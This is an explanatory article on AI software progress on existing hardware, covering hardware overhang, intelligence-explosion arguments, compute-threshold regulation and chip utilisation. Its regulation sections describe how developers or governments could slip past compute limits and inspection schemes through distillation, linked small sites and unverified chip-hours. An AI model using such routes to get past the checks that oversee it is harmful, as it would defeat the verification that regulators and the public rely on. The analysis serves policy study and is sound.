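# Software gains on existing hardware: hardware overhang, algorithmic progress and self-improving AI

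## Hardware, software and the argument in outline

Software gains on existing hardware are improvements in artificial intelligence (AI) that require no additional or faster computer chips. A developer might design a model that needs fewer calculations to learn, clean up the text it learns from, or rewrite the code that drives the chip so that less of it sits idle. For more than a decade, these gains have accompanied enormous growth in hardware, and researchers disagree about how much each has contributed to AI's progress.

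The subject has drawn more attention since AI systems began to help with AI research. Better software makes an AI system a better researcher, and it may then find further software improvements without any new chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. His statement does not distinguish better software from better hardware. The argument about existing hardware depends on that distinction, so a few terms need defining first.

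### Compute and its three uses

A modern general-purpose AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This takes a vast number of multiplications and additions. Researchers count them in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. They measure a machine's speed in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs each second.

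Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps statistics on AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A single chip working at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would need roughly 16,000 years to do that much computation. A hundred thousand such chips would need 58 days if they all ran at full speed throughout, which real chips do not.

"Compute" is the general word for the amount of calculation available or used, and AI companies spend it in three ways.

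Training compute is used to make a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into pre-training, in which the network learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and post-training, in which developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics. Inference compute is used to run the finished model. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use much more of it per question. Experimental compute is used for research trials, most of which the public never hears about.

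Popular accounts of AI development tend to leave out the experiments that precede a final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list trials at various sizes, synthetic data, tests of ideas and whole models that stay unreleased among the things companies pay for before that run. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 compute spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, but "training" here evidently covers much more than final runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate by Josh You that final runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI gives about $4.1 billion for all research and development compute and $2.7 billion for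 inference.

All three uses can draw on the same pool of chips. This matters once AI systems do research, because an automated researcher uses inference compute to think and experimental compute to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat inference for research as a separate input. They found no public data on how much of it the companies use.

### What counts as software

Forethought counts every improvement to AI other than more compute as software. This definition covers at least five kinds of work.

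- Architecture is the arrangement of the network. The best-known change is the move from LSTMs, older networks that process a text one piece after another, to the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the relevant parts of the input.
- Training method covers how the network learns: how large to make it for a given quantity of data, which errors to penalise, how to use rewards in post-training.
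- Data work includes filtering, choosing the mixture of sources, and generating synthetic examples.
- Low-level code includes kernels, the small routines that tell a chip in what order to fetch numbers and multiply them.
- Ways of running a finished model include longer reasoning before an answer and "scaffolding", the surrounding programs that give a model tools, memory and a way to carry out plans.

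"Software progress" is a safer term for all of this than "algorithmic progress", the name many writers use. Epoch AI, in a newsletter essay, considers "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer because better data may account for most of the gain.

Some algorithms have much more room for improvement than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that runs at 50% efficiency, which no programmer, human or artificial, can improve by more than a factor of two. Other algorithms have already improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. An AI that excels at writing kernels could thus produce rapid progress that stalls once the kernels are nearly perfect, unless it can also improve the parts of the process that remain slow.

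### More chips, better chips, better software

Hardware contributes to AI progress through more chips and through more powerful chips. Forethought treats both separately from software, largely because hardware improvements take longer to have an effect. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and post-training improvements take less. A new chip technology takes many months, because factories have to adopt it and then print a stock of chips. New factories take years. Software research also happens entirely on computers and inside AI companies, so Forethought expects AI to automate it before chip design or chip manufacturing.

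Training compute has grown through two hardware sources, more chips and faster chips, and through longer training runs, which are easily overlooked. Epoch AI estimates that, among leading models since 2018, the number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold a year, the FLOP/s of each chip 1.41-fold, and the length of the run 1.53-fold. More chips explain about two fifths of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. Longer runs keep the same machines busy for more days, and that cannot go on for long, because at 1.53-fold a year a three-month run becomes a two-year run within five years.

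### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

To compare software with hardware, researchers measure a software gain by the compute it saves. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. For training, one level that Cunningham and colleagues suggest is the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The measure is then how much training compute a given year's software needs to predict text as well as GPT-2 did.

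Suppose a model needed 100 units of training compute, and better software brings this down to 25. Training efficiency has risen fourfold. A developer can pocket the saving and train the same model for a quarter of the compute, or spend the old budget in full. The 100 units then buy what 400 units would have bought with the old software. This larger figure is the effective compute:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{efficiency gain since a reference date} \times \text{physical compute}$$

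The two factors multiply, so a developer who also increased its hardware fivefold would have 500 physical units and 2,000 effective ones. The fourfold factor is also called the compute-equivalent gain, because it measures how much more compute the old software would have needed to match the new.

The formula assumes that the gain is the same for small and large models, which may well be false. Epoch AI's essay describes innovations whose savings grow with the amount of compute a developer uses. If the gain depends on scale in this way, "fourfold" is true only at one model size, and measured efficiency can rise simply because developers use more compute.

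Distillation causes a different problem. It trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student may reach a given level of capability with very little training compute. Conventional accounts leave out the compute used to train the teacher. The same essay notes that distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing level of capability but does not make a higher level possible. In the example, distillation would let 25 units do what used to take 100, but it would not let 100 units do what used to take 400.

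The same arithmetic applies to inference. A fourfold gain in inference efficiency lets a fixed stock of chips run four times as many copies of a model, or the same copies for four times as long, but it does not make the model more capable. A gain in training efficiency can produce a better model. Both kinds of gain help an AI research effort, but estimates of one do not apply to the other.

### Two yardsticks from hardware

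Growth in training compute provides a comparison for rates of software progress. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models, the most compute-intensive of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Some models depart from the trend. Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as an exception to OpenAI's practice of multiplying training compute by around 100 with each generation.

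Hardware performance per dollar grows much more slowly. Epoch AI divided the combined computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. By this measure, performance per dollar grew 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then climbed steeply as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market. The figures use the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, which can differ considerably from performance on real workloads.

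Most of the fivefold growth therefore came from spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, and 3.5 times 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the observed trend even though the two series start in different years.

Speed per chip has also grown faster than memory size and bandwidth. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), a study of NVIDIA's products from the mid-2000s to 2025, finds that speed on 16-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, or grew about 62% a year. Memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double, growing about 23% a year. As a result, it has become steadily harder to supply data to the arithmetic units fast enough to keep them busy.

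At these rates, a 50% yearly improvement in training efficiency from software would do as much for a fixed budget as newer chips do, and a fivefold yearly improvement would match the whole growth of frontier training compute. Most published estimates of the actual improvement are several-fold a year, with very wide error bars.

The yardsticks also show how much faster software would have to improve if hardware stood still. If software gains were threefold a year, a figure used purely for illustration, alongside the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year. With hardware frozen, software alone would have to deliver that fifteenfold growth to keep the old pace. Counted in doublings, software would have to improve about two and a half times as fast as before, and effective compute would accelerate only if software improved faster still.

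### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the case for rapid self-improvement on existing chips runs as follows.

1. Existing hardware is underused. Today's software leaves part of each chip's capacity idle and draws less capability than it could from the calculations the chip does perform. The dispute is over how much of this any software could recover, given that some of the idleness comes from physical limits such as slow memory.
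2. Software can improve a great deal. It has already cut the training compute needed for a given performance many times over. Critics answer that much of the measured gain came from better data, or from a few inventions that pay off only when training compute grows as well.
3. AI can do the research that finds such improvements. Here people disagree about whether systems that do well on clearly specified tasks can take over the whole job, including the judgement about which ideas deserve a trial.
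4. Each gain pays for the next, despite diminishing returns and fixed compute. The dispute is whether a doubling of research effort still yields at least a doubling of efficiency as the easy discoveries run out, and whether a shortage of compute for experiments would hold up even a very large workforce of AI researchers.

The conclusion is that AI could improve itself quickly, and at a growing speed, without new chips. This is usually called a software intelligence explosion, meaning a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress while hardware and human labour stay fixed. Usage varies, and Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme mathematical case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

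The gain from using idle capacity is limited, since no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity, so any very large gain has to come from better algorithms and data. Even fully automating research would not guarantee that progress keeps accelerating. Forethought expects progress to speed up at first when AI takes over the work, then slow down again if the feedback is too weak. Good overlooked this condition when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and Cunningham and colleagues single out his statement as an example of the mistake.

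Informed opinion is split on this last premise. Forethought gives the software loop roughly even odds of sustaining an acceleration by itself, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively calculate that the feedback is currently too weak to do so but is getting stronger. Epoch AI's essay leans towards the view that compute bottlenecks will prove strong, but does not rule out an explosion.

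The argument assumes fixed hardware but does not predict it. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. AI progress could therefore accelerate through chips and software together even if acceleration from software alone would have died out, and Forethought considers the combined route the more likely of the two.

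## What "hardware overhang" means and what follows from it

"Hardware overhang" is the usual name for a surplus of hardware that could run many copies of a new program as soon as it is finished. The surplus matters because the effect of a software advance depends on how much hardware is available to run it. A human-level program would change little at first if one copy filled the largest computer in the world, but it would change a great deal if that computer could run a million copies on the day the developers finished. The idea is older than today's AI, and people have since extended the term to several different situations.

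### From Good to AI Impacts

Good's idea of an intelligence explosion did not depend on surplus hardware. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected the first machine to outthink people to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he declined to guess what principles later machines would devise. In a passage that Vernor Vinge quoted in *Technological Singularity*, Good called it "more probable than not" that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He did not discuss in that passage how much hardware would be available for the new designs.

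By the 1990s, the case for expecting AI soon rested largely on the price of hardware. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that the fastest experimental supercomputers were already "within striking distance" of human brainpower. But he expected AI research to wait for cheaper machines, because these supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars, physicists needed them for simulations that nothing cheaper could do, and the world already had plenty of human minds. Hardware can therefore exist for years without being available for AI research, which later writers on overhang sometimes overlook.

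In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford University asked what would happen if the cheap hardware arrived before the software. They argued that the delay would lead to a more sudden "singularity", by which they meant the upheaval that an intelligence explosion would bring.

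The philosopher Nick Bostrom then gave hardware a place in a general account of how fast AI might improve, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, reproduces his equation:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort that people or machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Hardware might have low recalcitrance, because a project could simply buy orders of magnitude more of it. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall and optimisation power to rise around the time AI reached human level. He thought the step from there to radical superintelligence was more likely to take somewhere between minutes and years than to take decades.

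*Hardware overhang* (2018), by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, gives the definition that many people now cite. Under this definition, an overhang exists if the world already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when the software for them is finished. Owners could divert that hardware from other uses, and one powerful system would quickly become many. If the software instead arrived while the hardware to run it was still expensive, powerful AI would remain rare for a while.

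### Many copies, or better algorithms

*Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place, defines overhang differently, as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computers far more efficiently than the old ones did. Its example comes from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark problem in production planning. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. A 1988 computer running the 2003 algorithm could therefore have solved the problem far faster than it did at the time.

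The AI Impacts definition is about how many copies of a model existing hardware can run, while the LessWrong definition is about how far today's algorithms fall short of better ones. An overhang can exist under one definition and not the other. If a company has 100,000 chips and its new model needs all of them to run a single copy, there is no overhang in the AI Impacts sense. There is still one in the LessWrong sense if an undiscovered algorithm could do the same work on ten chips. If the model instead needs only ten chips and no algorithm could use fewer, the company can run 10,000 copies at once, which is an overhang only in the AI Impacts sense.

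People who use the term do not always say which of these they mean. Zach Stein-Perlman reports in *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) that he asked some friends to define it and got different answers. His more substantial complaint is that very little hardware would be enough to train human-level AI with arbitrarily good methods, so the statement that enough hardware "already exists" is nearly meaningless until somebody specifies the algorithms. Similarly, the claim that today's algorithms waste hardware is almost certainly true, but it is informative only with an estimate of how much better the algorithms could get and how soon anyone would find the improvements.

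### Why late software would mean a sharper change

Shulman and Sandberg started from an argument made in various forms by Moravec and others. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post from the day after the two presented their work, gives it in three steps. Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser chips, will bring inexpensive processors with the power of a human brain by about 2040. Such processors will lead to human-level AI within 30 years. Human-level AI will then lead to an intelligence explosion, which should come by 2070. The abstract of Shulman and Sandberg's paper gives a shorter timeline, with the software taking only two decades and human-level AI arriving before 2060.

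Critics usually attack the step from cheap processors to human-level AI, since people can have a powerful computer without knowing how to make it intelligent. Shulman and Sandberg reviewed the evidence and found a real link between hardware and AI performance, though it was weak in many fields. Better hardware had helped a good deal in chess, text processing and computer vision, but software improvements often brought bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable increase in machine intelligence.

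Sandberg's explanation is that AI progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot do what a thousand people do in ten years. If so, more hardware and staff would speed up progress only a little, and the software might come long after the hardware.

The next premise is that a working AI can use more hardware to think faster, tackle harder problems or run in more copies. Sandberg assumes that its effective intelligence is proportional to the hardware it gets, so the speed of any intelligence explosion depends on how much hardware is available when the AI arrives.

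That amount depends on when the software comes. If the software is easy, somebody will build the first human-level AI as soon as a large project can barely afford the computer. The AI will occupy most of that computer, leaving no room for a second copy, so growth has to wait for new hardware, at roughly the pace of Moore's law. If the software is hard, hardware keeps getting cheaper for years after it is powerful enough for a human-level AI. Once someone has the missing insight, the same project can run a great many copies almost immediately.

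The effect could be strong. If performance per dollar kept growing at Epoch AI's recent rate of 49% a year, which is a generous assumption, a project that could afford one copy at the start could afford roughly 54 after waiting ten years for the software, 2,900 after twenty years and 157,000 after thirty.

Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gentle intelligence explosion, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He found a late but smooth transition hard to defend. The sharp case worried him because it would leave societies unprepared and reward whoever cut corners on safety to be first. He saw problems with the remedies he could think of. One was to speed up software development now, which is presumably hard, since nobody has already done it. Another was to slow down Moore's law, which he doubted anyone would want.

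The conditional argument is strong, but it assumes that hardware accumulates for other reasons while AI lacks a key idea. That was a fair description of 2010, when the market for processors had little to do with AI. It fits neural networks badly, because more compute makes them more capable without any great new insight. If abilities grow step by step as developers add compute and refine the software, AI could take decades to arrive without a surplus of hardware ever building up. The late, smooth transition that Sandberg found incoherent would then be possible.

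### Little hardware stands idle

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a response to Bostrom, makes the related point that any AI that showed promise would probably already be running near the limit of the hardware its developers could provide. Expecting a large reserve of unused hardware means expecting researchers to "leave money on the table". It also argues that testing and tuning would take considerable time, because hardware for that work would be scarce too.

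A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* applied the same reasoning to text. Bostrom had suggested that a human-level AI might improve very fast by reading the internet. The participant asked why a machine that could read so quickly would not have read most of it already, on its way to human level. This is what happened with language models. Developers trained them on enormous quantities of web text when they were far below human level in most respects, and had used most of the available text before anyone could call the models human-level.

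Another participant raised a possible reply and then undercut it. A machine below some threshold might be unable to use the resource at all, while one above it could use everything at once. The sudden change would then come from the threshold, which the overhang does not explain.

The spending figures support the critics. Companies whose training costs have more than tripled every year, and whose researchers compete with paying customers for the same machines, do not have a large stock of idle hardware. The chips in game consoles and office computers do not change this conclusion much. Stein-Perlman is right that forecasters should consider the hardware a laboratory uses and could use if it wanted, rather than the global supply.

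A laboratory also has some room to scale up quickly by moving compute from experiments to a final training run. If final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, as Josh You estimates, the company could in principle have put the whole amount into a single run about ten times as large as those runs combined. But it would have had to give up the experiments it used to learn how to do the run well. That tenfold increase is also far smaller than the thousandfold surplus that decades of waiting would have produced.

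### The cluster that trained a model can run it

One version of the overhang can exist despite the competition for chips. Training a neural network takes far more compute than running one copy of it, whereas Sandberg's early scenario assumed that the first human-level AI would need most of its developers' computer just to run. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on about eight. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) claims that if something like today's language models reaches human-level generality, the hardware used to train it will be able to run millions of copies at once.

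The arithmetic is easy to check. Take a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the size of the largest known one, and suppose that it lasts 100 days. The cluster then sustains

$$\frac{5\times10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}}{100\times 86{,}400\ \text{s}} \approx 5.8\times10^{19}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

Suppose also that the model uses 1 trillion parameters (mostly the weights of its connections) for each token it processes. A token is a word or a piece of one, on average about three quarters of an English word. Each parameter costs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. A copy that produces 10 tokens a second therefore needs

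$$2 \times 10^{12} \times 10 = 2\times10^{13}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

and the cluster can run

$$\frac{5.8\times10^{19}}{2\times10^{13}} \approx 2.9\ \text{million copies}$$

Ten tokens a second is about 450 words a minute, faster than most people read and much faster than anyone types. The owner could instead run fewer, faster copies, such as 290,000 at 100 tokens a second, if the chips can generate tokens that fast.

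The assumed trillion parameters matter less than they seem to. Training on a token costs about six operations per parameter, against two for generating one. If *D* is the number of tokens in the training run, *T* its length in seconds and *s* the speed of each copy in tokens a second, the parameters cancel:

$$\text{copies} \approx \frac{6PD/T}{2Ps} = \frac{3D}{Ts}$$

where *P* is the number of parameters. If the whole run in the example were ordinary pre-training, the cluster would have processed about 83 trillion tokens, or 9.6 million a second. Generating text costs a third as much per token, so the same arithmetic yields 29 million tokens a second, enough for 2.9 million copies at ten each.

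By this formula, the gap between the compute needed to train a model and to run it also grows with scale, as the commenter on AI Impacts pointed out. Developers who triple the size of a model usually triple its training data too. Training then takes nine times as much compute, while running each copy takes only three times as much. A cluster that could finish the larger training run in the same 100 days could therefore run three times as many copies.

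This estimate is close to an upper limit, because chips do less useful arithmetic when generating text than when training. Each copy generates its tokens one at a time, and the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory for each token. Many copies can share a single fetch, but the arithmetic units are still idle much of the time. If the cluster runs at a quarter of its training speed, it can run about 720,000 copies instead of 2.9 million, and at a tenth it can run 290,000.

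Memory also limits how many copies can run. Each copy has to keep a record of the text it is working on, and the record grows with the length of the text. Suppose the cluster consists of chips with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and 80 gigabytes of memory, roughly the specification of Nvidia's H100, and they reached 40% of that speed in training. The cluster then has about 145,000 chips and 11.6 million gigabytes of memory. That is four gigabytes for each of 2.9 million copies, and the model's weights have to fit in the same memory. If a long research task took up ten gigabytes per copy, the cluster could hold fewer than 1.2 million copies, however fast its chips were. The limit is tighter for the many large models that use only some of their weights for any one token, because they must keep all of them in memory.

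Several hundred thousand copies, working day and night, is still a far larger workforce than any AI company employs. So an AI that arrives early, at the limit of what its developers can afford, would have more copies than Sandberg expected in his early scenario.

The change would not necessarily be sudden, because the developer's previous model could also run in very large numbers, and the new one may be only somewhat better. It would be sharp if one training run took the model past an important threshold, say from needing constant correction to working for weeks unaided. A reply on AI Impacts describes the extreme case, in which nobody has a capability before a training run and anyone with the weights can run many copies of it afterwards. A cluster full of copies also cannot train the next model or serve customers, and what 300,000 automated researchers could accomplish depends on how much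 compute is left for their experiments.

### Whether a pause would store up a jump

The idea of an overhang comes up in arguments about regulation. If governments limit the size of training runs for some years, the argument goes, chips will keep improving in the meantime, and developers will use all of the accumulated hardware at once when the limit ends. Progress would then come in one jump instead of in steps, which might be more dangerous.

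AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) uses "overhang" in yet another sense, to mean how quickly the leading laboratories could make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially with larger training runs. On this account, a restriction leads to rapid progress later under two conditions. The restriction must end suddenly or somebody must evade it, and progress must be able to catch up most of the way to where it would otherwise have been.

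How much catching up is possible depends heavily on spending during the pause. If a limit of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP lasted three years, the largest training run would otherwise have become 125 times larger, at the recent growth of fivefold a year. If companies keep buying chips as fast as before, they can make most of that increase on the day the limit ends. If their budgets stay flat, growth comes only from the 49% more performance that each dollar buys every year, so after three years the largest run could be only about 3.3 times as large.

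The result would probably be nearer the low figure, though not right at it. A company that is not allowed to train a larger model has less reason to build a larger cluster. Chip makers with fewer orders would invest less in factories and new designs, so even the 49% would be in doubt. Research would slow too. Engineers learn how to manage a very large training run from the slightly smaller one before it, so after three years without such runs, it would be unwise for them to increase the scale a hundredfold at once. They would more likely scale up in stages, each taking months.

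The obvious weakness in this reply is that a limit on training does not stop customers from paying to run existing models. Their demand for inference could keep chip factories busy through the whole pause. Most chips that run models can also train them, so whether hardware piles up depends on whether inference alone can support the boom.

The design of the limit could also matter. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a way to keep chips useful for running models but not for large training runs. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry generated text, but not the constant exchange of adjustments that a large training run requires. Chips with such limits could accumulate for years without adding much to what a developer could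 train when the pause ended, unless somebody also removed the limits.

Most software gains would not accumulate either. A developer who discovers a better method during the pause can use it at once in a run of the permitted size, so the improvements arrive gradually. The exceptions are methods that help only in runs above the limit, which could not be used until the limit was lifted.

So the pause argument is sound for a particular policy that limits only the largest training runs, leaves the chip market booming and ends overnight. Regulators could avoid most of the jump by raising the limit in steps. Even in the bad case, developers would be catching up to where they would have been without the pause, so the objection is about how fast AI would advance when the pause ends, not about AI reaching a higher level than it otherwise would have.

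### Why a fixed compute threshold loses force

Better software creates the opposite difficulty for regulators, because it lets developers do more without crossing a compute threshold. Several rules use training compute as a rough sign of risk. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train counts as a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Such thresholds are easy to state, and developers can calculate a model's training compute in advance, but that figure doesn't measure the quality of the software.

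Suppose that training efficiency improves threefold a year, the same illustrative figure as before. A level of performance that requires 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would require 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years and 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> in four. To keep supervising models at that level, the regulator would have to divide the threshold by three every year.

A limit on the number of chips weakens even faster, because the chips improve too. With speed per chip growing 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, if the training run stays the same length. A model that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 5,600 two years later. Scher and Thiergart worry about installations of about this size. They expect that developers could link several sites with some 5,000 chips each and carry out a large training run across them. A government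 that wanted to break an agreement secretly would probably choose this method, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres.

Inspection gets harder as software improves. Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme in which a data centre records what its chips do and inspectors check the records, for instance by repeating part of the work on machines that both sides trust. The data centre complies if the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Suppose inspectors can verify 95% of the chip-hours. If software efficiency triples each year, then after about two years and nine months the remaining 5% can do as much as all of them could at the start. An inspection that was strict enough when the parties signed would by then leave room for the run they meant to forbid.

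The threshold may erode more slowly than these figures suggest. If the largest software gains appear only in very large runs, a developer who stays under the threshold misses much of the benefit. A fixed threshold also still catches the leading models, because their training compute has grown much faster than any regulator has raised the limit. But it gives less and less assurance about what developers below it can do. Distillation weakens that assurance further. Unless the rule also counts the teacher's training compute, a student model can stay far below the threshold even if its teacher was far above it.

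Lowering the compute threshold each year would help for a time, but it would also restrict universities and small firms whose models pose no special danger. Scher and Thiergart use the threshold as a proxy because it is easier to define and verify than what they would prefer to regulate. In their view, an ideal agreement might let a developer proceed only after an international body had approved its case that the system is safe, and future rules may also have to cover post-training and inference.

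## How much of a chip's capacity is used

Chips normally do fewer useful calculations than they could, which is the most literal way for hardware to be underused. Most large training runs reach between a fifth and a half of the manufacturer's specified speed, and chips that generate text often reach less than a tenth. Better low-level code can recover part of the difference with almost no change to the model.

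### Measuring utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that does useful work for the model. Engineers usually call it model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, and *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOP required per token}}{\text{peak FLOP/s}}$$

The FLOP required per token depends only on the model's design. If the software repeats some calculations to save memory, the repeats do not count toward model FLOP utilization (MFU), so a chip can run constantly and still have a low MFU.

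The company Reflection has published enough about its language model Beam to work through an example. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for any one token. It is a "mixture of experts", a network with many specialised sub-networks and a router that picks a few of them for each token. At six operations per active parameter, pre-training on 23.8 trillion tokens required

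$$6 \times 23.4\times10^{9} \times 23.8\times10^{12} \approx 3.3\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Reflection used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days. With a peak of 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each, they could have performed

$$6{,}144 \times 2.25\times10^{15} \times 21.9 \times 86{,}400 \approx 2.6\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The run therefore used about 13% of the cluster's theoretical capacity. Reflection's own measurements give a similar result. MFU averaged 18% during training steps, and 77% of the run's duration went into steps that Reflection kept. Multiplying these gives 14%. Developers generally quote only the MFU during training steps, which makes a run look more efficient than it was overall.

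### Where the capacity goes

A chip's arithmetic units can work only on numbers that have arrived from memory. Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, studied a version of Nvidia's H100 that can do 835 trillion operations a second and read 3.9 trillion bytes a second, or 214 operations for each byte read. A calculation that does fewer operations per byte will leave the arithmetic units idle some of the time, however well it is programmed.

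Multiplying large matrices easily exceeds this threshold, because the chip uses each number many times. The small steps in between, such as rescaling a layer's outputs, fall far below it. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report from Nvidia, puts matrix multiplication at about 70% of execution time for Llama 3 405B, a "dense" model that uses all its parameters for every token. The share is under 50% for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model whose many small sub-networks divide the work into smaller pieces.

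Communication between chips takes up more time. Large models do not fit on one chip, so engineers divide them among many, and the chips have to keep exchanging partial results. A mixture of experts also has to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the answers. Nvidia's engineers found that this traffic can take up to 60% of training time if nobody optimises it. The delay depends on how many chips share fast links. In H100 systems only eight do, so a group of 64 has to use slower connections. In the newer GB200 systems 72 chips share fast links, and traffic is no longer the main obstacle. The engineers then found that the ordinary processors could not issue instructions fast enough to keep the chips busy.

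Another loss comes from pipelines. Engineers often split a model's layers into successive stages on different chips and pass small portions of data, called micro-batches, from stage to stage. The last stage has nothing to do until the first micro-batch reaches it, and the first stage runs out of work before the last one finishes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of the Llama 3 models, gives the ratio of this idle time to working time as

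$$\frac{P-1}{V \times M}$$

where *P* is the number of stages, *M* the number of micro-batches, and *V* the number of separate slices of the model that each stage holds. With 16 stages, 32 micro-batches and one slice each, the idle time is 47% of the working time. If each stage instead holds four thinner slices from different depths of the network, data reaches it sooner and the figure falls to 12%.

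The formula also explains why adding chips can lower utilisation. If engineers double the number of pipelines but keep the total batch the same, each pipeline gets half as many micro-batches, and the 12% becomes 23%. Meta saw a mild version of this when it went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips without enlarging the batch, and MFU fell from 43% to 41%.

Finally, chip failures reduce the capacity used. In most large training runs, all the chips work in lockstep, so one failure stops the whole run. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every three hours, but still kept effective training time above 90%. This gets much harder on larger clusters. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 95% to 97% effective training time on about 32,000 chips at Meta. With 100,000 chips, they expected a failure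 every 18 minutes. Restarting took up to ten minutes, which would have left as little as eight minutes in every 18, or 44%, for training.

Such figures also omit the time lost to restarts. Beam's training recovered from 103 interruptions, and the chips typically resumed work within ten minutes. But they took another 34 minutes to reach 90% of their normal speed, and in 19 cases the run crashed again before returning to full speed.

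### Why generating text uses so little

Because a model writes one token at a time, the chip has to read the weights again for each token. In a 16-bit format, each weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per token. The chip therefore performs one operation per byte it reads, but would need to perform 214 per byte to use its full computing capacity.

For each token, the chip that Siavashi and colleagues used needs 4.1 milliseconds to read the 16 billion bytes of a dense model with 8 billion parameters, and 0.019 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. The arithmetic units are therefore busy about 0.5% of the time, and rewriting the code can't change that as long as the chip serves one conversation with this model in this format.

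Training avoids the problem because the whole text is available from the start, so thousands of tokens can go through a layer together. The chip reads each weight once and uses it thousands of times. The same applies when a finished model reads a user's prompt, a phase called prefill. Siavashi and colleagues compared prefill with generation in four models. In the dense layers, the chip's activity counter averaged 92% during prefill and 9.4% during generation for one to eight conversations at once.

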